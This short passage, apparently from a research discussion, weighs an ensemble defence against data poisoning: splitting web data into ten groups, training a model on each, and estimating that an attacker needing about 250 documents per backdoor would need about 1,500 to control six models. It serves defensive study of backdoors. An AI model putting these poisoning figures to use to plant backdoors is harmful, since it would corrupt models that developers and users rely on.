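Training one language model per website is impractical, but a developer could divide the sites into ten groups and train a model on each. An attacker who writes on many sites can reach all ten groups. If a backdoor takes about 250 documents regardless of the amount of clean text, the attacker would need about 1,500 to control six of the ten models. That is six times as many as for a single model, but each of the ten models would train on only a tenth of the text.
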